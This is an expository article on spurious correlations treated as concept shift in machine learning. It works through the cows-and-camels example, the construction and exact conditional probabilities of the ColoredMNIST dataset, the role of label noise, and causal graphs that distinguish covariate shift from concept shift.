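# Spurious Correlation as Concept Shift: How Environments Change P(Y|X), and the ColoredMNIST Dataset

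## Environments, spurious correlations and changes in P(Y|X)

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but that nobody should expect to hold in the same way elsewhere. A model that relies on one can score well during development and fail in use. Researchers study this problem under several names, including shortcut learning, dataset bias and out-of-distribution generalization. One line of this work treats it as a change in P(Y|X), the probability of the answer given the input, from one source of data to the next. Its best-known test case is ColoredMNIST, a 2019 dataset of coloured handwritten digits.

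In supervised classification, a developer has examples that each pair an input X (such as a photograph) with a label Y (the animal in it), and wants a rule that gives the right label for new inputs. A loss function scores each prediction. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. A rule's risk is its average loss over a distribution of examples, which for this simplest loss is the probability of a mistake. Nobody can compute the risk exactly from a finite sample, so developers usually pick the rule with the lowest average loss on the training examples. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), and ordinary neural-network training is a version of it.

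ERM assumes that future examples will follow the same distribution as the training examples. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) drop this assumption and suppose that the data come from several environments. An environment, which many authors call a "domain", is one of the conditions under which people collect data, such as a hospital, a country, a year or a camera. The variables X and Y are the same in every environment, but each environment e has its own joint distribution over them. ERM pools the examples from all the training environments and ignores which environment each example came from. Researchers often discard that information even earlier, when they prepare the dataset. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers working under different conditions. The makers of MNIST, which is derived from those digits, shuffled the writers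 so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that after the shuffle, nobody can tell what was stable from writer to writer.

### Cows and camels

The standard example is a thought experiment from the same paper. People photograph cows mostly in green pastures and camels mostly in deserts. A network trained on these pictures can reach a low error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it then misses an obvious cow on a sandy beach. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cow pictures show a green pasture in the first country and 90% in the second. The link between cows and green is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that the link reflects where people take photographs and not what cows are.

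The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), though later retellings have changed the details. The paper ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. The service tagged the cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of the two cows by the sea. The paper did not include camels or train a network on cows. Instead, it measured recognition of wild animals in pictures from fixed cameras at 20 locations in the American Southwest. A classifier that saw whole images made errors on 19% of test pictures from the locations where it had trained and on 41% from new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate still more than doubled at new locations. The failure is large, but we cannot tell from these numbers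 alone which part of the joint distribution changed.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal, meaning that two variables go together by coincidence or because a third variable drives both. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word more loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, closely read 65 papers on the subject and found very few that relied on a causal definition. The others judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, would generalize, would be used by a human, or was harmful. A correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense can still be useful for prediction. For example, the height of the tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated only because the moon governs both, but the correlation is stable enough to be a good basis for prediction.

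Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when they do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Similarly, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that these correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when the data distribution shifts. This sense of the word matters here because it refers to differences between environments.

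### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels in any environment factors into two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

The first factor, P(X), is the distribution of inputs, and the second, P(Y|X), is the probability of each label given the input. *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) defines covariate shift as a difference in P(X) between environments and concept shift as a difference in P(Y|X). Both can occur at once, so "covariate shift" below refers only to cases where P(Y|X) stays the same.

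Hospital images are a good example of covariate shift. Laboratories stain and light tissue differently, so slides from two hospitals look different, but whether a cell is cancerous should not depend on the stain. For concept shift, Robey and colleagues describe a process in which the label and the environment both help cause the input. They note that other authors call the result spurious correlation, and they give ColoredMNIST as an example.

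Some arithmetic shows how this works for the cows. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common everywhere, and that 10% of camel pictures have a green background in every country. Add a third, coastal country where only 5% of cow pictures do. (These figures are invented; only the 80% and 90% come from the original example.) Suppose too that, for a given animal, the background is independent of how much of the animal is visible. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a picture shows a cow are then

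(how much better the visible shape fits a cow than a camel) × (how much more often cows than camels have this background)

The first term is the same everywhere. For a green background, the second term is 0.8/0.1 = 8 in the first country, 9 in the second and 0.5 on the coast. If an animal is half hidden behind a bush, and the visible part is four times as likely to belong to a camel as to a cow, its shape term is 1/4. The odds in favour of a cow are then 2 in the first country, 2.25 in the second and 0.125 on the coast.

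| Environment | Cow pictures with green background | P(cow), given green background only | P(cow), given green background and half-hidden animal | P(cow), given green background and cow in plain view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 80% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Second country | 90% | 0.90 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Coastal country | 5% | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1 |

The best guess for the half-hidden animal changes from cow in the training countries to camel on the coast, even though the pixels are identical, and this change is concept shift. The best guess for the cow in plain view stays the same, because its shape is enough to identify it whatever the background. If every picture were like that one, the correlation between cows and green would still vary widely between countries, but P(Y|X) would not change.

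A change in a spurious correlation counts as concept shift only if the rest of the input leaves some doubt about the label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes a dataset of coloured digits designed to violate this condition. The correlation between colour and label reverses between training and test, but P(Y|X) stays the same.

The literature in this area uses at least three conflicting conventions for its terminology. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to standardize it in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*. Where the input determines the label, they define concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed, which is stricter than the usage of Robey and colleagues. Where the label determines the input, as a disease determines its symptoms, they define it as a change in P(X|Y) while P(Y) stays fixed.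 The cow example fits the second definition, since the animals are equally common everywhere and only their backgrounds differ.

They also proposed "concept shift" as a replacement for "concept drift", but the older term is still used, now usually for change over time in a stream of data. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines "real" drift as a change in P(Y|X) between two moments, whether or not P(X) changes too. In its example, a reader of property news has bought a house and starts looking for a holiday destination, so different articles become relevant even though the articles themselves are the same.

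In that example the concept, relevance to this reader, has changed, but in the cow example it has not. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* about the cow on the beach, where the model fails even though the meaning of "cow" is the same. "Concept shift" is therefore a slightly unfortunate name for what happens in ColoredMNIST and similar datasets. The term refers to a change in P(Y|X), which can happen without any change in what the label means.

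### Worst-case risk, and why more data does not help

If environments differ, good performance on average is a weak goal, because the average depends on which environments happened to supply the data. The usual goal is a low risk in the worst environment. Write Rᵉ(f) for the risk of a rule f in environment e, and let E be the set of all environments in which the rule might have to work, including those that contributed no training data. The task is to find the f that minimizes

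max over e in E of Rᵉ(f)

Arjovsky and colleagues and Robey and colleagues both adopt this objective. It is demanding because the maximum is taken over environments that nobody has observed, and it is hopeless without some restriction on E. Something has to stay the same between the training environments and the rest, and a method's success depends on whether it assumes the right thing stays the same.

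Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) stays the same, and ERM estimates P(Y|X). With enough data and a flexible enough model, pooled training converges on the right probabilities for each input, and these remain right when the mix of inputs changes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang et al., 2023) proves a strong form of this for maximum-likelihood training, which is ERM with a particular loss. If the model family contains the true P(Y|X), then for a broad class of such families no algorithm beats plain training on the original data by more than a constant factor. The excess risk in the new environment shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples.

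The result requires the model family to contain the true P(Y|X). When it does not, giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new environment can help. The inputs also have to overlap. If a new country has only snowy pictures and the training countries have none, the training data do not determine P(Y|X) for snowy pictures. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measures of concept shift are then ill-defined, and they instead compare each input with its near neighbours in the other environment.

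More data from the same environments cannot correct the error caused by a change in P(Y|X), because the model is estimating the wrong quantity. If we pool equal numbers of pictures from the first two countries, the best estimate for the half-hidden animal on green is a 68% chance of a cow. A million more pictures from those countries would give that figure to several decimal places, but on the coast the chance would still be 11%. Several works call this perhaps the hardest kind of shift, including *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which explains that P(Y|X) is what a supervised model tries to estimate.

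A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how strong the pull towards the wrong feature can be. A variable X₁ causes Y, and Y in turn causes X₂:

- X₁ is random with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Since X₂ is nearly a copy of Y, least-squares regression on the pooled data (in equal parts) puts a weight of 15/16 on X₂ and 1/16 on X₁. Its mean squared error is below 1 in both environments. A rule that uses X₁ alone has errors of 10 and 20, so it looks far worse in any ordinary validation test. But if a new environment fixes X₂ at one million regardless of Y, the pooled rule predicts values near 940,000, while the error of the X₁ rule is still the variance of the noise in Y. All the figures for the pooled rule hold in the limit of infinite data. Ahuja and colleagues prove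 a general version of this result for a family of linear and polynomial models. They show that when a feature is an effect of the label, or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased no matter how many examples it is trained on.

Real networks have another weakness that is easy to confuse with this one. ERM-trained models tend to rely on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn, as Ye and colleagues describe, and a green background is easier to learn than the outline of a cow. A network may therefore fail on a cow in plain view on a beach, even though P(Y|X) has not changed and a better fit to the same distribution would have given the right answer. More varied data can fix this failure. Fixing a failure caused by a change in P(Y|X) requires a training procedure that ignores a feature even though it improves predictions in every training environment.

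To do that, it needs some sign of which feature to give up, and the difference between 80% and 90% might be such a sign. Pooled training discards this difference. Invariant risk minimization, the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built ColoredMNIST, is an attempt to use it. This raises two questions: when is a spurious correlation a change in P(Y|X), and can training on several environments remove its effect?

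## How ColoredMNIST is built, and how its colours change P(Y|X)

MNIST, long used as a first test for image classifiers, contains 70,000 small greyscale images of digits. To build ColoredMNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues merged the ten digits into two classes, gave about a quarter of the images the wrong class label, and coloured each image red or green with a probability that depends on the resulting label. Because they chose every probability, we can calculate P(Y|X) exactly in each environment, which isn't possible for real photographs such as those of cows.

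### The construction

The recipe has four steps:

1. The digit bit D is 0 if the digit is between 0 and 4, and 1 if it is between 5 and 9.
2. The label Y starts as a copy of D and then flips with probability η = 0.25.
3. The colour bit C starts as a copy of Y, including any flip, and then flips with probability p. This colour-flip rate is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.
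4. The image becomes red if C = 1 and green if C = 0.

The classifier must predict Y from the coloured image, which shows the digit and its colour but not whether either flip occurred. The environments differ only in p.

A handwritten 7 in the first training environment has a digit bit of 1. Its label starts at 1 and has a 25% chance of being flipped. The colour bit then starts at the label's value and has a 20% chance of being flipped. If neither is flipped, the result is a red 7 with label 1. If the label is flipped to 0, the colour bit starts at 0, and the most likely result is a green 7 with label 0. The colour is therefore a clue to whether the label was flipped, but the shape isn't, because a 7 looks the same either way.

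The original code splits 50,000 MNIST images into two training environments of 25,000 and uses another 10,000 for testing. It shrinks each image to 14 × 14 pixels and stores it as two colour layers, one of them blank. Other versions differ slightly. For example, *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) puts 30,000 images in each training environment. These details don't affect the probabilities below, which describe how the data are generated rather than any particular sample.

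### P(Y|X) in each environment

The input X is a whole image, but only D and C matter for predicting the label. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) argue in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* that handwriting style, position and small rotations have no connection with the label or the environment once we know the digit and the colour. So P(Y|X) equals P(Y|D, C), provided the digit is legible.

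Of 1,000 sevens in the first training environment, an average of 750 keep the label 1, and of these 600 are red and 150 green. The other 250 get the label 0, and of these 200 are green and 50 red. So 600 of the 650 red sevens have label 1, a probability of 600/650 = 0.923, while for green sevens the probability is 150/350 = 0.429.

Bayes' rule gives the same calculation for any η and p:

P(Y=1 | D=1, C=1) = (1−η)(1−p) / [(1−η)(1−p) + ηp]

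P(Y=1 | D=1, C=0) = (1−η)p / [(1−η)p + η(1−p)]

In the first formula, (1−η)(1−p) is the probability that neither bit flips, and ηp is the probability that both do. Those are the only two ways to get a red image of a high digit. In the second formula, only the colour flips in the first term, and only the label flips in the second. The same formulas hold for low digits with the labels and colours swapped, so a green 3 is as likely to have label 0 as a red 7 is to have label 1.

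| Environment | p | Colour agrees with digit bit: P(Y=1 \| D=1, C=1) | Colour disagrees: P(Y=1 \| D=1, C=0) | Digit bit alone: P(Y=1 \| D=1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 0.2 | 0.923 | 0.429 | 0.75 |
| Second training | 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Test | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.964 | 0.75 |

This is concept shift in the sense of the previous section. The same image of a green 7 probably has label 0 in both training environments and almost certainly has label 1 in the test environment. The test row is the second training row with the two colour columns swapped, because flipping the colour 90% of the time is the same as swapping red and green and then flipping 10% of the time.

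The last column stays at 0.75 because step 2 is the same in every environment. In the first training environment, for example, 65% of sevens are red and 35% are green, and 0.65 × 0.923 + 0.35 × 0.429 = 0.75. A classifier that saw only the digit would therefore face no concept shift.

As in the cow example, the odds that a 7 has label 1 are the product of a shape term and a colour term. The shape term, (1−η)/η = 3, is the same in every environment, and only the colour term changes. For a red 7, the colour term is (1−p)/p, which is 4 in the first training environment, 9 in the second and 1/9 in the test environment. For a green 7, it is the reciprocal, p/(1−p).

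Because the formulas condition on D, they hold whatever the proportion of high digits. If the dataset is balanced, we can also describe it starting from the label. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) studies a two-bit version of ColoredMNIST in which Y is a fair coin toss and D and C are independent noisy copies of it. With equal classes, this gives the same joint distribution as the original recipe, so we can check the table against the paper's results. On a scale from −1 to 1, the paper's best predictor for the pooled training data gives 0.889 for a red 7 and −0.308 for a green 7, which correspond to probabilities of 0.944 and 0.346. The formulas above give the same values for p = 0.15, the average of the two training rates.

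P(X) also changes, though less visibly. With balanced classes, half the images are red in every environment, and the mix of digits is constant, so counting colours or digits separately would not reveal the change. Only the pairing of digit and colour differs: the share of sevens that are red falls from 65% and 70% in the training environments to 30% in the test. ColoredMNIST therefore combines a change in P(X) with a change in P(Y|X), and the change in P(Y|X) causes the trouble. Every combination of digit and colour is common in every environment, so the test contains no unfamiliar kinds of image.

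Federici and colleagues also measure the concept shift with the conditional mutual information I(Y; T | X), where T indicates whether an example comes from the training or the test data. This is the average amount by which learning T would reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who has already seen the image. For ColoredMNIST it is 0.219 nats, compared with 0.693 nats of uncertainty in a fair coin toss. It is 0.283 nats given only the colour and exactly 0 given only the digit.

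### How accurate simple rules can be

By construction, the label agrees with the colour with probability 1−p and with the digit bit with probability 1−η. These probabilities are therefore the population accuracies, meaning the expected accuracies on unlimited data, of rules that read the colour or the digit perfectly, respectively.

| Rule | First training (p = 0.2) | Second training (p = 0.1) | Test (p = 0.9) |
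|---|---|---|---|
| Colour: predict 1 for red, 0 for green | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit: predict 1 for 5–9, 0 for 0–4 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Reversed colour: predict 0 for red, 1 for green | 20% | 10% | 90% |

No rule that uses both bits can beat the colour rule in training. When the bits agree, they give the same prediction. When they disagree, the label matches the colour 57% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second. The digit should therefore affect a good classifier's confidence, but not its choice of label.

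In the test environment, the best rule also uses colour alone, but it assigns each colour the opposite label from the best training rule, so the two rules disagree on every image. Trained networks behave roughly as this predicts. In the original experiment, an ordinary network had 17.1% accuracy in the test environment.

A developer who does not know the test colours in advance cannot aim for 90%, because the best accuracy that any rule can guarantee is 75%. A fixed rule's accuracy is a linear function of p, so its accuracy at p = 0.5 is the average of its accuracies at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. At p = 0.5 the colour is unrelated to the label, and no rule can score above 75%. A rule that scores more than 75% in the second training environment (p = 0.1) must therefore score less than 75% in the test (p = 0.9). The digit rule is optimal by the worst-case standard, even though it is less accurate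 than the colour rule in both training environments.

Accuracy understates how badly the pooled predictor does in the test environment, because its wrong predictions are also confident. Kamath and colleagues calculate its squared loss there as 0.985, compared with 0.375 for the predictor that uses only the digit. Always predicting 0, which is halfway between the two classes on their scale, would give a loss of only 0.5.

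### Why these probabilities

Both training values of p are below η, so colour predicts the label better than shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues intended this, so that any algorithm that only minimizes training error would tend to exploit colour. If p were above 0.25 in training, ordinary training would probably rely on the digit's shape instead, and the dataset would not expose the weakness of ordinary training. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) notes that colour is right 85% of the time on average in the pooled training data, so ERM will focus on it.

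Colour is also much easier to learn than digit shape, an advantage that the probabilities do not capture. A network can detect colour by comparing the total brightness of the two layers, but it has to learn the shapes of ten digits to recover D. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) notes that this difference makes models more susceptible to the spurious correlation. ColoredMNIST therefore combines a change in P(Y|X) with a preference for easy features, two difficulties that the previous section treated separately.

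The two training environments use different values of p because that difference is the only evidence in the training data that colour is unreliable. If both values were 0.15, the pooled training data would have the same distribution as before, so ERM would learn the same predictor. But colour would then be as stable as shape across the training environments, and more accurate, so no method could identify it from the data alone as the feature to drop.

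The training environments give only weak evidence that the link between colour and label is unstable. Federici and colleagues measure the concept shift between them at 0.0085 nats, about a twenty-fifth of the shift between training and test. A method that looks for instability has to detect that a green 7 has label 1 with probability 0.429 in one environment and 0.25 in the other, and then stop relying on colour, even though this lowers training accuracy by about ten percentage points.

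Because the test environment reverses the correlation between colour and label, a low test accuracy points clearly to a model that relies on colour. At p = 0.9 the colour rule scores 10%, far below chance. It would tie with the digit rule at p = 0.25 and fall only to chance at p = 0.5. A reversal this complete, from 90% agreement to 10%, tests a method severely, but it loses some realism and is little evidence of how often correlations reverse in practice.

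η is the same in all three environments, so P(Y|D) stays constant and there is an invariant relationship to find. The value of η also imposes the 75% ceiling, which looks odd at first for MNIST digits.

### What the label noise does

P(Y|X) changes between environments only because 25% of the labels are wrong, which leaves some doubt about the label even when the digit's shape is known. As η approaches 0, the shape term (1−η)/η grows without limit and outweighs any fixed colour term. The next table shows this effect for the green 7, with the same three values of p as before.

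| Label-flip rate η | First training (p = 0.2) | Second training (p = 0.1) | Test (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.25 | 0.964 |
| 0.10 | 0.692 | 0.50 | 0.988 |
| 0.05 | 0.826 | 0.679 | 0.994 |
| 0.01 | 0.961 | 0.917 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between colour and label is equally strong in every row, because step 3 does not involve η, so the colour rule still scores 80%, 90% and 10%. But when η is 0, every 7 has label 1 whatever its colour, and P(Y|X) is the same in all three environments. The environments then differ only in how often each digit appears in each colour, which is covariate shift, even though the correlation reverses in the third. The changing correlation produces concept shift only when there is label noise.

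P(Y|X) changes between environments only because the colour is based on the label after flipping. If step 3 used D instead of Y, the colour would carry no information about the flip. A 7 of either colour would then have label 1 with probability 0.75 in every environment, even though the colour would still match the label 65%, 70% and 30% of the time. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) includes a similar variant, in which the label depends on whether the digit is odd or even and colour has no further effect on it.

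How much the concept shift affects accuracy also depends on η. When η is below 0.1, the digit bit gives the best guess for every image in all three environments, so a classifier that picks the likelier label loses no accuracy from the shift, even though the probabilities change. In the pooled training data, colour becomes a better predictor than the digit once η exceeds 0.15, the average colour-flip rate. The original dataset uses η = 0.25, well above this threshold.

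Experimental results are consistent with this arithmetic. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* reports results for networks trained at a range of label-flip rates η. ERM learned the digit's shape and performed well when η was below 0.1, already did worse than IRM between 0.1 and 0.2, and learned the colour above 0.2. Colour is equally easy to learn at every noise level, so ERM's success at low noise suggests that ease of learning alone is not enough to cause the failure.

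*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) found the same pattern in text classification. It raised the label noise step by step while keeping a spurious feature of the text unchanged. As the genuine signal weakened, ERM-trained models relied more on the spurious feature, and their performance collapsed when the test data reversed that feature's correlation with the label.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) calls invariant features "fully informative" if the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once we know them. ColoredMNIST with η = 0 meets this condition, but the original, whose labels are noisy, does not. The paper argues that most datasets with human labels do meet it, because people label a digit or an animal by looking at the object and not at its colour or background. The exception it gives is a picture in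 which the object is blurred, so the annotator relies on the background. If that is right, ColoredMNIST is more like a collection of blurred photographs than an ordinary labelled dataset.

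## Which causal structures make P(Y|X) change

According to Robey and colleagues, concept shift arises when the label and the environment both help cause the input. This is a claim about causes, but the calculations for ColoredMNIST used only probabilities and would give the same results under several causal structures. Causal graphs can distinguish these structures.

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. An equation computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. In ColoredMNIST, for example, one equation computes the label from the digit bit and a random flip. Arjovsky and colleagues define a new environment as the result of changing one or more of these equations and leaving the rest alone. ColoredMNIST's environments differ only in the equation for the colour. The graphs below include the environment e as a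 variable, with an arrow to each variable whose equation it changes.

### How a common effect links its causes

Robey and colleagues distinguish the image that we observe, X, from an underlying image that the environment has not yet altered, called U here. On a pathology slide, U is the tissue and X is the picture of it after staining and lighting. Both of their graphs contain the arrows U → X ← e. In both, e is independent of U and Y, so every hospital has the same mix of tissue and diagnoses. The graphs differ in one arrow:

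- **Covariate shift:** the label is connected to U but has no arrow of its own into X.
- **Concept shift:** the label also has an arrow into X, as when someone colours a digit according to its label.

The odds form of Bayes' rule, which gave the probabilities for cows and sevens, also shows what the extra arrow can do. Since Y is independent of e,

P(Y=1|X, e) / P(Y=0|X, e) = [P(X|Y=1, e) / P(X|Y=0, e)] · [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

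Only the first ratio on the right involves the environment. It measures how much better the image fits label 1 than label 0. If this ratio differs between environments, so does P(Y|X).

The label can be independent of the environment and yet depend on it once we have seen the image. Suppose we mix equal numbers of images from ColoredMNIST's second training environment and its test environment. Half the images from each source have label 1, so knowing an image's source doesn't help predict its label. But among the red images, those from the training environment have label 1 with probability 0.9, and those from the test environment with probability 0.1. The source now strongly predicts the label, although neither affects the other. The same thing happens with any two independent causes when we select cases by their common effect.

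Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, use this argument to conclude that anyone who assumes covariate shift is implicitly treating the input features as causes of the label. Covariate shift means that the label is independent of the environment given X. If the environment affects X, this independence generally fails when the label affects X too.

They also describe an exception. Suppose we predict a disease from risk factors, such as smoking, and from symptoms. Regions differ in how common the risk factors are, but the disease behaves the same way everywhere. The probability of disease is then proportional to

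P(disease | risk factors) · P(symptoms | disease)

and neither term depends on the region. Symptoms are effects of the disease, but they do no harm here because the region does not act on them directly. Colour would be equally harmless in ColoredMNIST if the colour-flip rate p were the same everywhere.

The exception applies only when the classifier sees the risk factors. Suppose it sees only whether a person coughs, and that 90% of people with the disease cough and 10% of people without it do. If 10% of people in a region have the disease, a coughing person there has it with probability 0.5. If 1% have it, the probability is 0.08. P(Y|X) differs between the regions even though region has no direct effect on coughing. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) explains that P(Y|X) is sensitive to P(Y) whenever we predict a cause from its effect. Robey and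 colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the label is independent of the environment.

### Concept shift without an arrow from label to image

Even when labels are equally common everywhere and don't affect the image, P(Y|X) can change if the label and the background share a hidden cause, or confounder. Ahuja and colleagues draw this as one of three graphs for an animal's shape, its label and the background. The shape causes the label in all three. In the other two graphs, the background is either unrelated to both, which gives covariate shift, or an effect of the label, as colour is in ColoredMNIST.

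In the confounded version of ColoredMNIST, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped, not on the label itself. An image becomes green if its label was flipped and red if it was not, and the colour then switches with probability p. The flip causes both the label and the colour, but the label has no influence on the image. In each environment, a green 7 has label 1 with the same probability as in the original ColoredMNIST.

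However, colour alone no longer helps predict the label. Green makes label 0 more likely for a 7 but label 1 more likely for a 3. If high and low digits are equally common, these effects cancel out, and half the green images have label 1 in every environment. P(Y|X) therefore changes between environments even though colour and label are uncorrelated in each one.

Selection can also correlate colour with label. Suppose we colour each image by a coin toss, then keep it with probability 1−p if the colour matches the label (red for 1, green for 0) and with probability p otherwise. Colour and label have no common cause, and neither affects the other, but both affect which images survive. Ahuja and colleagues used this method with clean labels to build their dataset with a constant P(Y|X). If 25% of the labels were flipped first, their formula would give the same three probabilities for the green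 7 as before. The surviving images would have the same joint distribution as the original ColoredMNIST, so nobody could tell the two datasets apart by analysing them.

| How an image gets its colour | What links colour and label | Accuracy of the original colour rule | P(Y=1) for a green 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy of the label (original) | The label causes the colour | 80%, 90%, 10% | 0.429, 0.25, 0.964 |
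| Noisy copy of the flip | The flip causes both | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.429, 0.25, 0.964 |
| Coin toss, then selection, with noisy labels | Both affect which images remain | 80%, 90%, 10% | 0.429, 0.25, 0.964 |

(Each cell with three figures gives the first training, second training and test environments in that order. The accuracies assume equal numbers of high and low digits.)

Federici and colleagues give a realistic example of this kind of selection, in which a model learns to predict cholesterol from blood pressure using data only from people who complained of chest pain. The model overestimates cholesterol for the general population at every blood pressure.

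In all three versions in the table, the colour carries information about the flip, which is the part of the label that the digit doesn't determine. The relationship between colour and flip depends on the environment. Arjovsky and colleagues make their main theorem equally general. They define the label as the sum of a stable term and noise, and allow the remaining features to be correlated with that noise in any way. An arrow from the label to the image is one way to produce such a correlation.

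### When the arrow is there and P(Y|X) stays the same

The arrow is not sufficient either, as ColoredMNIST without label noise has already shown: P(Y|X) cannot change if the image determines the label.

P(Y|X) can also stay the same when X leaves some doubt about Y. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2025) uses chest X-rays as an example of the concept-shift graph. The disease affects the X-ray, and so do the hospital's protocols. But suppose the hospitals differ only in the format of a serial number printed in the corner. Within each hospital, the format is the same for sick and healthy patients, so the ratio in Bayes' rule does not change. If one hospital instead used a portable scanner mainly for its sickest patients, traces of that scanner would be evidence of disease there and might mean little elsewhere. Both cases have the arrows Y → X ← e. A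 graph can guarantee that two variables are independent, but an open path between them only makes dependence possible.

The covariate-shift graph needs a similar qualification. Robey and colleagues write G(u, e) for the picture that environment e makes of the underlying image u, and assume that

P(Y=y | U=u) = P(Y=y | X=G(u, e)) in every environment e

This compares the labels of corresponding images, such as the same tissue under two stains, whereas "P(Y|X) stays the same" normally refers to the labels of identical pixels.

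Suppose that 10% of pale cells, 50% of medium cells and 90% of dark cells are cancerous. Hospital A's stain leaves these shades unchanged, and hospital B's makes every cell one shade darker. The assumption holds, because a truly pale cell has a 10% chance of being cancerous at both hospitals. But a cell that looks medium is truly medium at A and truly pale at B, so the same image has a 50% chance of showing a cancerous cell at A and a 10% chance at B. This is concept shift by Robey and colleagues' definition, even though it comes from the graph they drew for covariate shift.

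X is a common effect of e and U, and U is connected to Y, so conditioning on X can link e to Y here too. The link disappears if the picture reveals everything about U that bears on the label. A whole slide with an obvious colour cast probably reveals enough, because a viewer can allow for the stain, but a tight crop of a single cell may not.

Robey and colleagues look for a classifier that gives the same answer before and after the environment transforms an image. In the example, it would have to treat pale cells like medium ones and medium cells like dark ones, so it would give every shade the same answer. Covariate shift in their sense is easy to handle only if different underlying images can be told apart without knowing the environment.

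### Do labels cause images, or images labels?

Researchers disagree about which way the causal arrow runs between image and label in ordinary image classification. Schölkopf and colleagues call inferring a cause from its effect anticausal prediction, and they consider handwritten digits an example. A person's intention to write a 7 causes a hand movement, which produces the image. In *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) go further, holding that most machine-learning tasks are anticausal. In their view, the real cause of a digit is a state of the writer's brain, and the label "7" is shorthand for all the brain states that amount to intending a 7.

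The causal direction matters to Schölkopf and colleagues because they assume that a causal mechanism does not depend on its input. If X causes Y, then P(Y|X) is the mechanism, and a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X). If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y), and P(Y|X) follows from P(X|Y) and P(Y), so it changes when either does. A model that predicts an effect from its cause should therefore be robust to covariate shift, according to *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019). The assumption is plausible for laws of nature, but Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that their paper proves no theorems.

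Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma, in which Eric takes the opposite view. People label most image datasets by looking at the images, so the image causes the label. Dataset makers also often use several annotators per image to bring P(Y|X) close to 0 or 1. If annotators everywhere follow the same process, P(Y|X) should hardly vary, and Irma concludes that this explains why ERM does so well in supervised learning. She adds an exception for labels that nobody read off the input, such as a biopsy result paired with an X-ray.

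The two sides mean different things by "label". If the label is the digit the writer intended, then P(Y|X) for a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 depends on local habits, such as whether people write a 1 with a long upstroke, whereas if the label is the digit an annotator reads, it depends only on the scrawl and the annotator. The two definitions agree for a clearly written digit, because the image shows which digit the writer intended and annotators will read it as that digit. Eric's conclusion therefore depends on clear images and shared annotators at least as much as on the direction of the causal arrow.

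*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) lists differences in annotation policy and annotators' experience as sources of change in P(Y|X) when the image causes the label. It calls this "annotation shift" and matches it to "concept shift" in the general literature. Here the concept itself changes, unlike in the example of the cow on the beach.

ColoredMNIST fits neither account neatly. The digit causes the label, and the label causes the colour:

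digit → label → colour ← environment

The image shows the digit, which is a cause of the label, and the colour, which is an effect of it. This structure matches the earlier example of risk factors, disease and symptoms, but adds the one arrow that von Kügelgen and colleagues rule out, from the environment to the effect. It also matches the regression problem in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The label is closest to Irma's biopsy, which contains information that the X-ray does not show. It is neither an intention nor a reading, because no writer or annotator could know about the random flip.

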